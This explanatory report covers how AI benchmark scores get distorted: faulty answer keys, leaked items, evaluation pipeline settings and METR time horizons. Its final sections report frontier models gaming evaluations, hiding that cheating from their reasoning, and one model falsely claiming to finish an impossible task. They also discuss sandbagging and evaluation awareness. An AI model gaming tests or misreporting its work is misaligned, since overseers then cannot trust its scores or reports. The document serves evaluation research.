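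In one of them, the attacker supposedly drains deposits by forcing a subtraction below zero, so the result wraps round to a huge number. The contract's version of the programming language checks every subtraction and cancels the transaction if the result would be negative. An agent that correctly sees no flaw there loses marks. OpenZeppelin sells security audits and was preparing its own AI tools, which gives it a reason to criticise a rival's test, but anyone can check its argument against the public code.

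### Why error rates depend on the search

The error rate is usually higher in a set of suspicious items than in the whole benchmark. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) measured the difference on the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about which of two chatbot replies is better. The label was wrong in 31.5% of the pairs that a statistical filter flagged, against 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. The rate also depends on which models check the labels and how many must agree. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors in all, but at least two of the three models consulted confirmed only 118, and all three confirmed only 38.

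Most questions flagged as errors can be false alarms. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks where most models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of them and confirmed 238 errors (23.8%), while 653 were false positives. Berriche and colleagues say that 23.8% is not an error rate for the benchmarks. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of reading long documents, also reports how its corrections were found. They came from questions that one system answered confidently but was marked wrong on, so the overall error rate is still unknown.

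An audit of randomly chosen items would give an unbiased error rate only if the auditors could recognise errors. In 2024, second reviewers checked a random sample of FrontierMath problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The set had changed since 2024, but this share is about eight times the 2024 error rate, which suggests that the earlier reviewers missed many errors.

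Land and Bikel search for wrong keys in a more systematic way. They gave 20,986 items from seven benchmarks to 114 models and fitted a curve to the results for each item. The curve comes from item response theory, a method for analysing human exams:

P(model matches the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − h)))

Here θ is the model's ability, h is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of matching the answer key is c for a very weak model and d for an extremely strong one. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit the curve with d fixed at 1 and again with d fixed at 0, then compare how well each version explains the answers. If the version with d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, and the key is probably wrong.

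This test flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled. Simply counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

One weakness of these figures is that GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts by combining the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they would reject a correct answer key and then confirm that it was wrong. The method is therefore useful for choosing which items human experts should check first, but it is a poor substitute for their review.

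### What a high score implies about broken tasks

A score on a benchmark with broken tasks mixes two pass rates. If b is the broken share, p is the pass rate on sound tasks and q is the pass rate on broken ones, then

observed score = (1 − b)p + bq

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Suppose that 30% of the tasks are broken and that the best model passed every sound one. Then

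0.803 = 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × q, so q = 0.34

The model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. If it passed only 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed 58% of the broken ones. The minimum is 28% with OpenAI's lower count of broken tasks and 42% with its higher count.

Lenient tests make passing easier, which explains part of this, but there are too few of them to explain all of it. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passed tasks. By the agents' count, 531 tasks are sound, so the model passed at least 56 broken ones. The agents judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. Even if the model passed all 30, it also passed at least 26 tasks with a different main fault, such as an unstated requirement or a misleading description. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4%, or about 69 tasks, and the same calculation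 with their figures leaves at least 36 passed tasks with other main faults.

The model may have passed those tasks by remembering the original fix or by working out the hidden requirement, for example by following naming conventions in the surrounding code. The reviewers may also have wrongly judged some tasks to be broken. OpenAI had looked for memorised answers in SWE-Bench Pro in February and found some, but no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. That counts against wholesale memorisation, although remembering one function name could be enough to pass a strict test.

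The arithmetic doesn't show which explanation is right. With 30% of tasks broken, a score of 80.3% is compatible with any pass rate on sound tasks from 72% to 100%. That range is much wider than the chance error of about 1.5 points for a test with 731 items.

FrontierMath's errors lowered scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part of the corrected version, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If correct answers to every faulty problem had been marked wrong, a model with that ability would have scored about 50% on the old version (0.58 × 0.87). Epoch AI reports that scores are higher across the board after the correction, but the ranking of models is similar. Claims about which model was best at mathematics therefore largely hold, but claims that models were still below a certain level do not.

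### A checklist for building sound tasks

Zhu and colleagues drew on such failures to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets two conditions for a trustworthy result. **Task validity** means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. **Outcome validity** means that the scorer gives credit if and only if the agent completed the task. On τ-bench, an agent could succeed with empty responses, without knowing anything about ticketing rules, which violates the first condition. The lenient tests in SWE-bench Verified violate the second.

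Under the checklist, makers should protect task validity by specifying the versions of all tools, clearing out data left over from earlier tasks, keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, and freezing the environment so that later users get the same test. They should also supply an automatic solver that proves each task is possible, and investigate odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones. To protect outcome validity, they should check that the scorer accepts different wordings of a right answer, doesn't pass an agent for listing every possible answer, and agrees with human graders if the scorer is a model.

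Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, overstated their ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points because its checks tried too few kinds of input. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark. The revision reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. This is the best evidence that the checklist improves accuracy, but it is only one case.

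Some benchmark makers now assess their own benchmarks against the list. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. A separate agent computes the scores with a standard program, so the tested agent doesn't score itself. Early trials exposed shortcuts, which the makers then closed. They say the main remaining gap is that the benchmark lacks a comparison with human researchers.

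### How researchers detect leaked questions

Researchers can test for contamination by writing new items that match the old ones in style and difficulty. In 2024, a team at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K with a new set called GSM1k. Some models did worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

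EVMbench's developers reported that the best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected group of smart contract flaws, and concluded that finding a flaw was the main difficulty. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) collected 22 real attacks on smart contracts that took place after every tested model had been released. On these attacks, agents found up to 65% of the flaws but exploited none of them in 110 attempts.

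The new tasks were harder than the old ones, so the fall from 72.2% to zero is not necessarily due to memorisation. Agents had to gather data from a copy of the blockchain, prepare the funds and make a profit, without hints. The detection results do not point clearly to memorisation either. The best detection rate was 47.5% on the old tasks and 65% on the new ones, although each new task contained only one flaw, which attackers had already shown to be real. The failed attacks on the new tasks are good evidence against the claim that agents can carry out such thefts unaided, but weak evidence about how much leaked answers had raised the old scores.

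A more direct way to detect leaked questions is to ask a model to recite the test. For each SWE-bench Verified task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. A second model judged how much each answer revealed, and staff reviewed the strongest cases by hand. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the problem and the fix from the task's ID number alone.

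When a model recites benchmark material, this proves that it was exposed to the material, but not how many points the exposure added to its score. A model that cannot recite a fix may still have learned something useful about it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, a task on the Django software, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had probably been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour.

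Comparing a benchmark's dates with models' training cutoffs is an easier way to spot possible leaks. About 36 of EVMbench's 40 code collections date from before August 2025, and OpenZeppelin gives training cutoffs of May 2025 for two Claude models and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. These models' training data could include many of the original audit reports, though the dates do not show that it does. EVMbench includes a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the benchmark out of future training data. The string does not help them filter out the original reports, which had already been public for months without one.

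Wrong answer keys offer another clue to leaked questions, because there is little reason for a model to agree with a wrong answer unless it has seen it in training. Land and Bikel checked how often reward models, which developers use to grade other models' answers, agreed with keys they had found to be wrong. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public sources, which may have included the test items. They may instead have tuned it towards the benchmark without training on the items, and it is impossible to tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

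### The price of private tests

Private items are less likely to leak, but their mistakes may take longer to find. Because EVMbench's data were open to everyone, OpenZeppelin could publish its four objections 12 days after the release. FrontierMath's errors, most of them in problems that outsiders could not see, remained for 19 months after its launch, until Epoch AI corrected them following its own review. This difference is in the expected direction, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways for the comparison to be a fair test of openness.

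Making a benchmark public only helps if somebody acts on the problems people report. The LessWrong contributor who audited SWE-Bench Pro reported problems to its maintainers and got no reply. Private benchmarks are rarely completely private. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Leaks and undetected errors can distort safety claims in different ways. Leaked answers make a model look better at a test than it is. This can raise a false alarm if the test measures hacking skill, or give false reassurance if it measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. A wrong answer key in a hacking test usually hides ability, so it can make a dangerous model look safe. A private test needs more checking before release than a public one, because its makers can't count on outsiders to find mistakes later.

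Epoch AI has avoided part of this trade-off in mathematics. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 problems that a model must answer with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. The problems were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them, so there was no solution to leak and no answer key to get wrong. The remaining risk is that someone translated a problem into Lean incorrectly, in which case a valid proof would prove the wrong statement. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18, and it warns that errors may remain.

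## How testing software and settings change a score

Two laboratories can put the same sound items to the same model and get very different scores, because each has to decide how to word the prompts, how much the model may write and how to read its answers. Berriche and colleagues express the score S of a model m as the result of five nested steps:

S = A( E( I( m, P(D) ) ) )

D is the dataset, P turns each item into a prompt, and I is inference, or running the model on the prompts. E extracts an answer from each response and scores it, and A aggregates the results into one number. Changing any of the five can change the score even if the model stays the same.

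Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in this way, using ten models and 48,662 questions. They looked for nine settings in each benchmark, such as the prompt template and the limit on response length, for a total of 72. The documentation left 36 undefined and was contradictory on another eight, so anyone relying on it alone would have had to guess 61% of the settings. The audit found 15 recurring faults, which between them affected all five steps.

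### Where the five steps go wrong

The choice of questions determines what a score measures. In four of the eight benchmarks, over 95% of the questions ask for facts, while in AthenaBench over 95% require analysis, such as working out how severe a software flaw is. Outsiders may also be unable to run the same questions as a benchmark's makers. SecBench reports 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 have been released, 661 of them in English.

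A prompt's wording can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. CyberMetric's prompt includes the instruction to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Google's Gemma-4 mostly copied the X instead of replacing it with a letter. Foundation-Sec, a security model, returned nothing for 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0%. With a clearer instruction and standard settings, it scored 85.2%.

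The largest fault in the inference step came from a stop sequence, text that makes the server cut off a response. RedSage-Bench's code uses a line break as the stop sequence, which suits a model that replies with a single letter. But Alibaba's Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and its reasoning contains a line break, so the server cut off the response before the answer. The scorer received empty text, and the model scored 0.0% on all five parts of the benchmark.

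Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, gave the model enough room to finish its reasoning, and deleted the reasoning before reading the answer. The model's scores on the five parts rose to between 81.4% and 90.1%, averaging 85.9%. None of the other nine models had this problem, so an evaluator who tested the software on one of them would have missed it.

A limit on response length caused a similar failure on SecEval. The benchmark allows five tokens (words or pieces of words) per response, but the Microsoft service that ran GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The scorer then searched the error messages for the letters A to D, found a few that happened to match the answer key, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

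The same responses can get different scores depending on how the software reads them. RedSage-Bench's code computes three scores from each set of responses, and none is named as the official one. Primus-Merged, a security model, scored 0.3% when its responses had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when they only had to begin with the answer, because the model often gave the right letter and then kept writing.

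Evaluators also have to decide what to do with responses the software can't read. On a CTI-Bench task about the causes of software flaws, Gemma-4 gave a readable answer to only 2 of 1,000 questions, and both were right. The benchmark's code ignored the other 998 and reported 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of the model's ability. It scored 70.9% after the auditors repaired the pipeline.

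Aggregate scores can combine numbers that mean different things. Gemma-4 seemed to be perfect at one security task but scored 9.5% on another, SecEval, which counts every question. Under the standard pipeline, its two scores were 70.9% and 78.3%.

### Rankings under a standard pipeline

Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models through one pipeline, with the same settings wherever the benchmarks allowed. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places on at least one benchmark.

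The ranking changed most on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions. Primus-Nemotron, a cybersecurity model, came first with 87% under the original pipeline but eighth with 76% under the standard one, behind all six general-purpose models. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was −0.47, so the order partly reversed. On the other seven benchmarks, ρ ranged from 0.03 to 0.73.

The choice of questions can't explain moves this large. When the auditors resampled the questions 5,000 times, every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. But they ran the models only once, so this check leaves out variation between runs.

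The average score rose on all eight benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 32.9 points, so the faults had mostly caused the tests to understate the models' ability. In a test for dangerous hacking skill, that would give false reassurance. Part of the rise may come from the auditors' choices, because SECURE and SecBench had no published scoring code and the auditors had to reconstruct it.

A common pipeline makes scores comparable, but it doesn't establish which way of measuring is right. An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question by asking the model to write an answer, or by checking which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. The standard pipeline uses written answers, which favours Qwen3.6.

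It also uses GPT-5.4 to extract and grade the answers, although GPT-5.4 is one of the ten models tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded nearly all of the other nine models' responses as a check for favouritism. Its verdicts matched GPT-5.4's 99.6% of the time, and GPT-5.4 still ranked first.

### Libraries, harnesses and providers

General-purpose benchmarks have similar problems, though some settings matter much less than others. Epoch AI compared how four software libraries run GPQA Diamond. The libraries use different prompts and different default temperatures, from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% depending on these settings. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so that difference is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw variation of the same size when it repeated the test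 with identical settings.

The harness has a much larger effect when a model has to work through many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. Two independent scores near 65% on 500 problems would rarely differ by more than 6 points by chance. According to OpenAI, switching the harness to Anthropic's Claude Code on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, changed both scores and costs on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers.

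Evaluators of open models also have to choose a provider, a company that runs the model for them. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on the GPQA Diamond benchmark through 15 providers, and its accuracy ranged from around 80% to below 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some providers cut responses short or refused requests because of heavy traffic. In a test of gpt-oss, one provider never received the reasoning effort setting, so all three effort levels gave the same result.

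This spread partly reflects unreliable service, because Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the provider still returned an error after several tries. In its regular testing, Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before reporting a score, but a less careful evaluator might not. The risk is greatest just after a release, when interest in a model is high. Epoch AI found that providers ran the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than older models.

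### How much a model may spend

A model that can use more tokens can try more approaches and correct more of its mistakes. OpenAI reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the tests did not measure the most the models could do. A claim based on these tests should state the token budget and describe the result as a lower bound.

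The harness affects how well a model uses a large budget. In long tasks, the record of earlier steps eventually outgrows what the model can take in at once. Some harnesses use compaction, which condenses the record while keeping what matters for the task. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges with compaction, so testing it without compaction would have understated its hacking ability.

OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. If each run costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average and spends c/p. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price, a model that succeeded 5% of the time would cost $3,360 per successful attack on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 5% success rate sounds low.

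### One harness for all or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about whether to use the same harness for every model or the best one for each. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve, show how much this choice can change a score. On the day OpenAI began releasing the model, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which does not favour any developer, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task.

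A fixed harness is meant to ensure that differences in set-up can't explain a gap between two models' scores. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. If one developer's engineers spent months on a harness and another's spent a week, the scores would partly reflect that difference in effort. A fixed harness can still be unfair, though. RedSage-Bench used the same stop sequence for all ten models, and it ruined the result of one.

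The argument for testing with the best harness is that capable users and attackers will not limit themselves to a standard one. OpenAI calls it a measurement failure when a harness or budget stops a model from doing something it otherwise could. An evaluator with only the standard result would have scored GPT-6 Astra 37 points below what it can achieve. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since its own model gained those points. The company also suggests its own product, Codex CLI, as a shared harness for comparing coding agents.

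The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other models on the standard harness. The 99.9% score supports a capability claim about GPT-6 Astra combined with OpenAI's features, but it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is better than a rival that ran without its own developer's features. The higher score is the better guide to whether a model has reached a danger threshold, provided the harness didn't contain help specific to the test.

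OpenAI's playbook also allows a compromise when comparing models, in which evaluators choose a small set of standard harnesses in advance. They could run every model on all of them and publish each result. This would cost more, but it would show whether a model's lead depends on the harness.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR takes a similar middle course when it measures time horizons. It uses a few practice tasks to choose each model's harness from a small selection, then runs the main test. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. That figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long o3 can work alone, and models often finish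 such tasks several times faster than people do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For tasks without a reliable human time, it uses an estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking.

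METR fits a curve to these results. If t is the time a task takes a human, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β )

When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate follows from the same curve:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. So a model with a headline figure of 12 hours can fail a fifth of the time on tasks that take little more than one hour. The curve with these values is close to METR's curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

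Some tasks closely resemble one another, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. It calculates the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time.

### The March 2026 correction

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalized steep slopes when fitting curves to the results. This technique, called regularization, can stop a fitted curve from following noise in the data. METR (2026) describes the penalty as a mistake. It made every curve slightly too flat, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

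A flatter curve can raise a strong model's horizon because METR has few tasks that are hard enough for such a model. The curve has to extend from shorter tasks, where the model usually succeeds, to the task length at which it would succeed half the time. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take humans 1.2 hours. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours if the slope is 0.6, 19 hours if the slope is 0.5, and less than 9 hours if the slope is 0.7.

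### Why high values are unstable

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. The larger test narrowed the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But no task was longer than 30 hours, and by February METR (2026) considered the enlarged test nearly saturated.

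With so few long tasks, reasonable changes to the analysis can move a strong model's horizon by hours. METR tried several on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the highest 50% horizon:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the human task times | 7 h 38 min |
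| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for errors in the times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes counterintuitively lowers its horizon. This happens because strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitting method flattens the whole curve to account for these failures. Without them, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

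The effect of the public tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no evidence of memorisation. METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine rather than a result of contamination, and that they show how much a few tasks can affect the overall result.

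Errors in the human times also tend to inflate the highest horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Tasks end up at the long end of the list partly because someone overestimated their length. METR estimates that adjusting for this would probably lower the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from zero to 60%.

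METR's published confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would mean roughly 6 to 24 hours, which covers every figure in the table except the last. The interval accounts for the limited choice of tasks, but not for errors in the human times or the choice of curve. In January, one of the method's main developers warned in a piece for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

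Measurement errors affect claims about the long-term trend less than claims about a single model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. At the seven-month pace, an error of a factor of two shifts a model's place on the trend by seven months, and the 20% correction shifts it by about ten weeks. But several of these errors mainly raise the measured horizons of the newest models, so they could make recent progress look faster than it was, even if the trend over several years is sound.

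In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test cannot reliably show which of two models above 16 hours is better, even if they differ greatly in ability. It also cannot reliably show whether a model has crossed a safety policy's threshold of, say, 40 hours.

METR has responded by adding harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Longer tasks should let METR measure longer time horizons, but they are expensive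 to time. If METR has to estimate most of their lengths, the new horizons will still depend on figures that can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

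## When the tested model distorts the result

Even with sound test items and sensible settings, a score can be wrong because of how the model behaves during the test. Reward hacking raises a capability score because the model gets credit for shortcuts. Scores fall when a model refuses tasks it could have completed or sandbags, which means deliberately underperforming. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or apparent recognition that it is in a test, can distort results in either direction. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with real users, but one that takes a realistic situation for a toy one may behave more carelessly.

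Several of these errors can affect the same score and cancel out. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses ten of those 50, and gets credit through shortcuts on ten others that it can't solve. Its score is 50%, which happens to be right. An evaluator who corrected only for the shortcuts would report 40%, and one who corrected only for the refusals would report 60%.

### How often models take shortcuts

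In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had tested for cheating had attempted it. AISI counts an action as cheating if it pursues the task's goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit, and either falls outside the task's scope or breaks a stated rule. This definition is broader than reward hacking because it includes attempts that earn no credit. AISI does not use the label to imply that a model meant to deceive anyone.

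In the tests, models had to hack to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer environment, but only within set limits. Nobody prompted them to cheat. Another language model, acting as an automated monitor, then read the record of each run and labelled any cheating. AISI ran each of five models 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates, and the table adds intervals calculated with the usual formula.

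| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11% to 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9% to 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5% to 10% |

The formula treats the runs as independent, so the true intervals are wider if AISI repeated the same tasks. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (its published report on the model's tests) attributes slightly different figures to AISI, 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5, which reverses their order. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, which may explain the difference.

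How often the models cheated did not rise or fall with their capability. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal, though five models from two developers are too few to rule out a trend.

These rates count attempts, and they are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. They do not measure how much cheating inflated AISI's published scores. Staff read the transcripts behind those scores by hand, and to AISI's knowledge no model has cheated successfully in them. Without that review, and if every attempt the monitor found had turned a failure into a success, GPT-5.4's score on these tasks could have been up to 14 points too high.

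Asking a model about its behavior is a poor substitute for checking it. When AISI asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, when Apollo Research gave the model an impossible programming task, it falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

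A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, also doesn't reliably show whether it cheated. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and in 87% of the cases where it cheated, it wrote none about the action. In 40% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, its reasoning gave no sign of it. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead.

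The American institute, CAISI, had searched its older test records for the same problem. In December 2025, it described two forms of cheating: finding the solution somewhere the task did not intend, and satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the task. Human reviewers confirmed each successful case, and most benchmarks had few. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that would not have worked as a real fix, which added about one percentage point to its score.

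A few unintended solutions distort scores more on a small benchmark. CAISI's version of the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench has 15 tasks, and several models found unintended solutions to at least three of them. Those three tasks could raise a score by 20 percentage points.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. On Cybench, another hacking benchmark, every model CAISI examined tried to guess the answer to at least one task, and none of the guesses were right. Frequent attempts to cheat can therefore leave a score unchanged, while a few successes on a short test can badly distort it.

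### How the scoring rule moves the headline

Once reviewers find cheating, they have to decide how to score it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4's successes on METR's tasks at first gave a 50% time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, which lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. If horizons double every seven months, the correction equals about eight months of progress.

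The choice mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and calculated its horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
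| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals more than two and a half years of progress if the figure doubles every seven months. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, over five years of full-time work, mostly reflects how little data remained. After METR excluded the runs with cheating, it had no results for several of its most informative long tasks.

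Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs, and in the other 80 it succeeds in 40 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count the cheating runs as failures, 50% if they exclude them, and 60% if they count them as successes.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task by permitted means, which is what a customer who wants working software needs to know. But it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of the 20 tasks without cheating.

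Excluding the runs where the model cheated is meant to show how often it succeeds when it works as intended. The resulting rate is accurate only if the model is as likely to cheat on tasks it could solve as on tasks it could not. If it cheats only when it is stuck, it would have failed all 20 excluded runs without cheating, so its true success rate is 40%, not 50%.

Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets credit from the scorer. Exploiting a fault in the testing software doesn't help with real work, so this rate is a poor estimate of skill. But it does give a ceiling, because even if the model could have solved all of the 20 tasks it cheated on properly, its rate would be only 60%. An evaluator claiming that a model is below a danger threshold should therefore publish the whole range from 40% to 60%. If the threshold is 70%, the model is below it under either scoring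 rule, but if the threshold is 50%, the result depends on which rule is used.

Hacking tests need to distinguish between kinds of cheating, because real attackers do not respect a task's scope. A model that reaches its target through a neighbouring system it was told to leave alone has broken the rules but shown a skill an attacker could use, while a model that gets the answer from the testing software has not shown such a skill. Evaluators who record only whether a run involved cheating cannot tell these cases apart.

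METR did not consider any of its three time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities, so the time horizon contributed little to the safety claim. The figures can't support a ranking either. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol is either behind it or far ahead, depending on which figure is used. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* adds that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

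### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Refusals are easier to find than cheating because they are usually explicit in the model's output. If a model refuses 20 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 60% of the rest, its score is 48%, and a reader who does not know about the refusals will underestimate its hacking ability. OpenAI's playbook calls for evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected. Evaluators can also test a version of the model with fewer restrictions, as AISI did on Zero Energy. In a safeguard test, the evaluator wants to measure refusals, so they are not an error.

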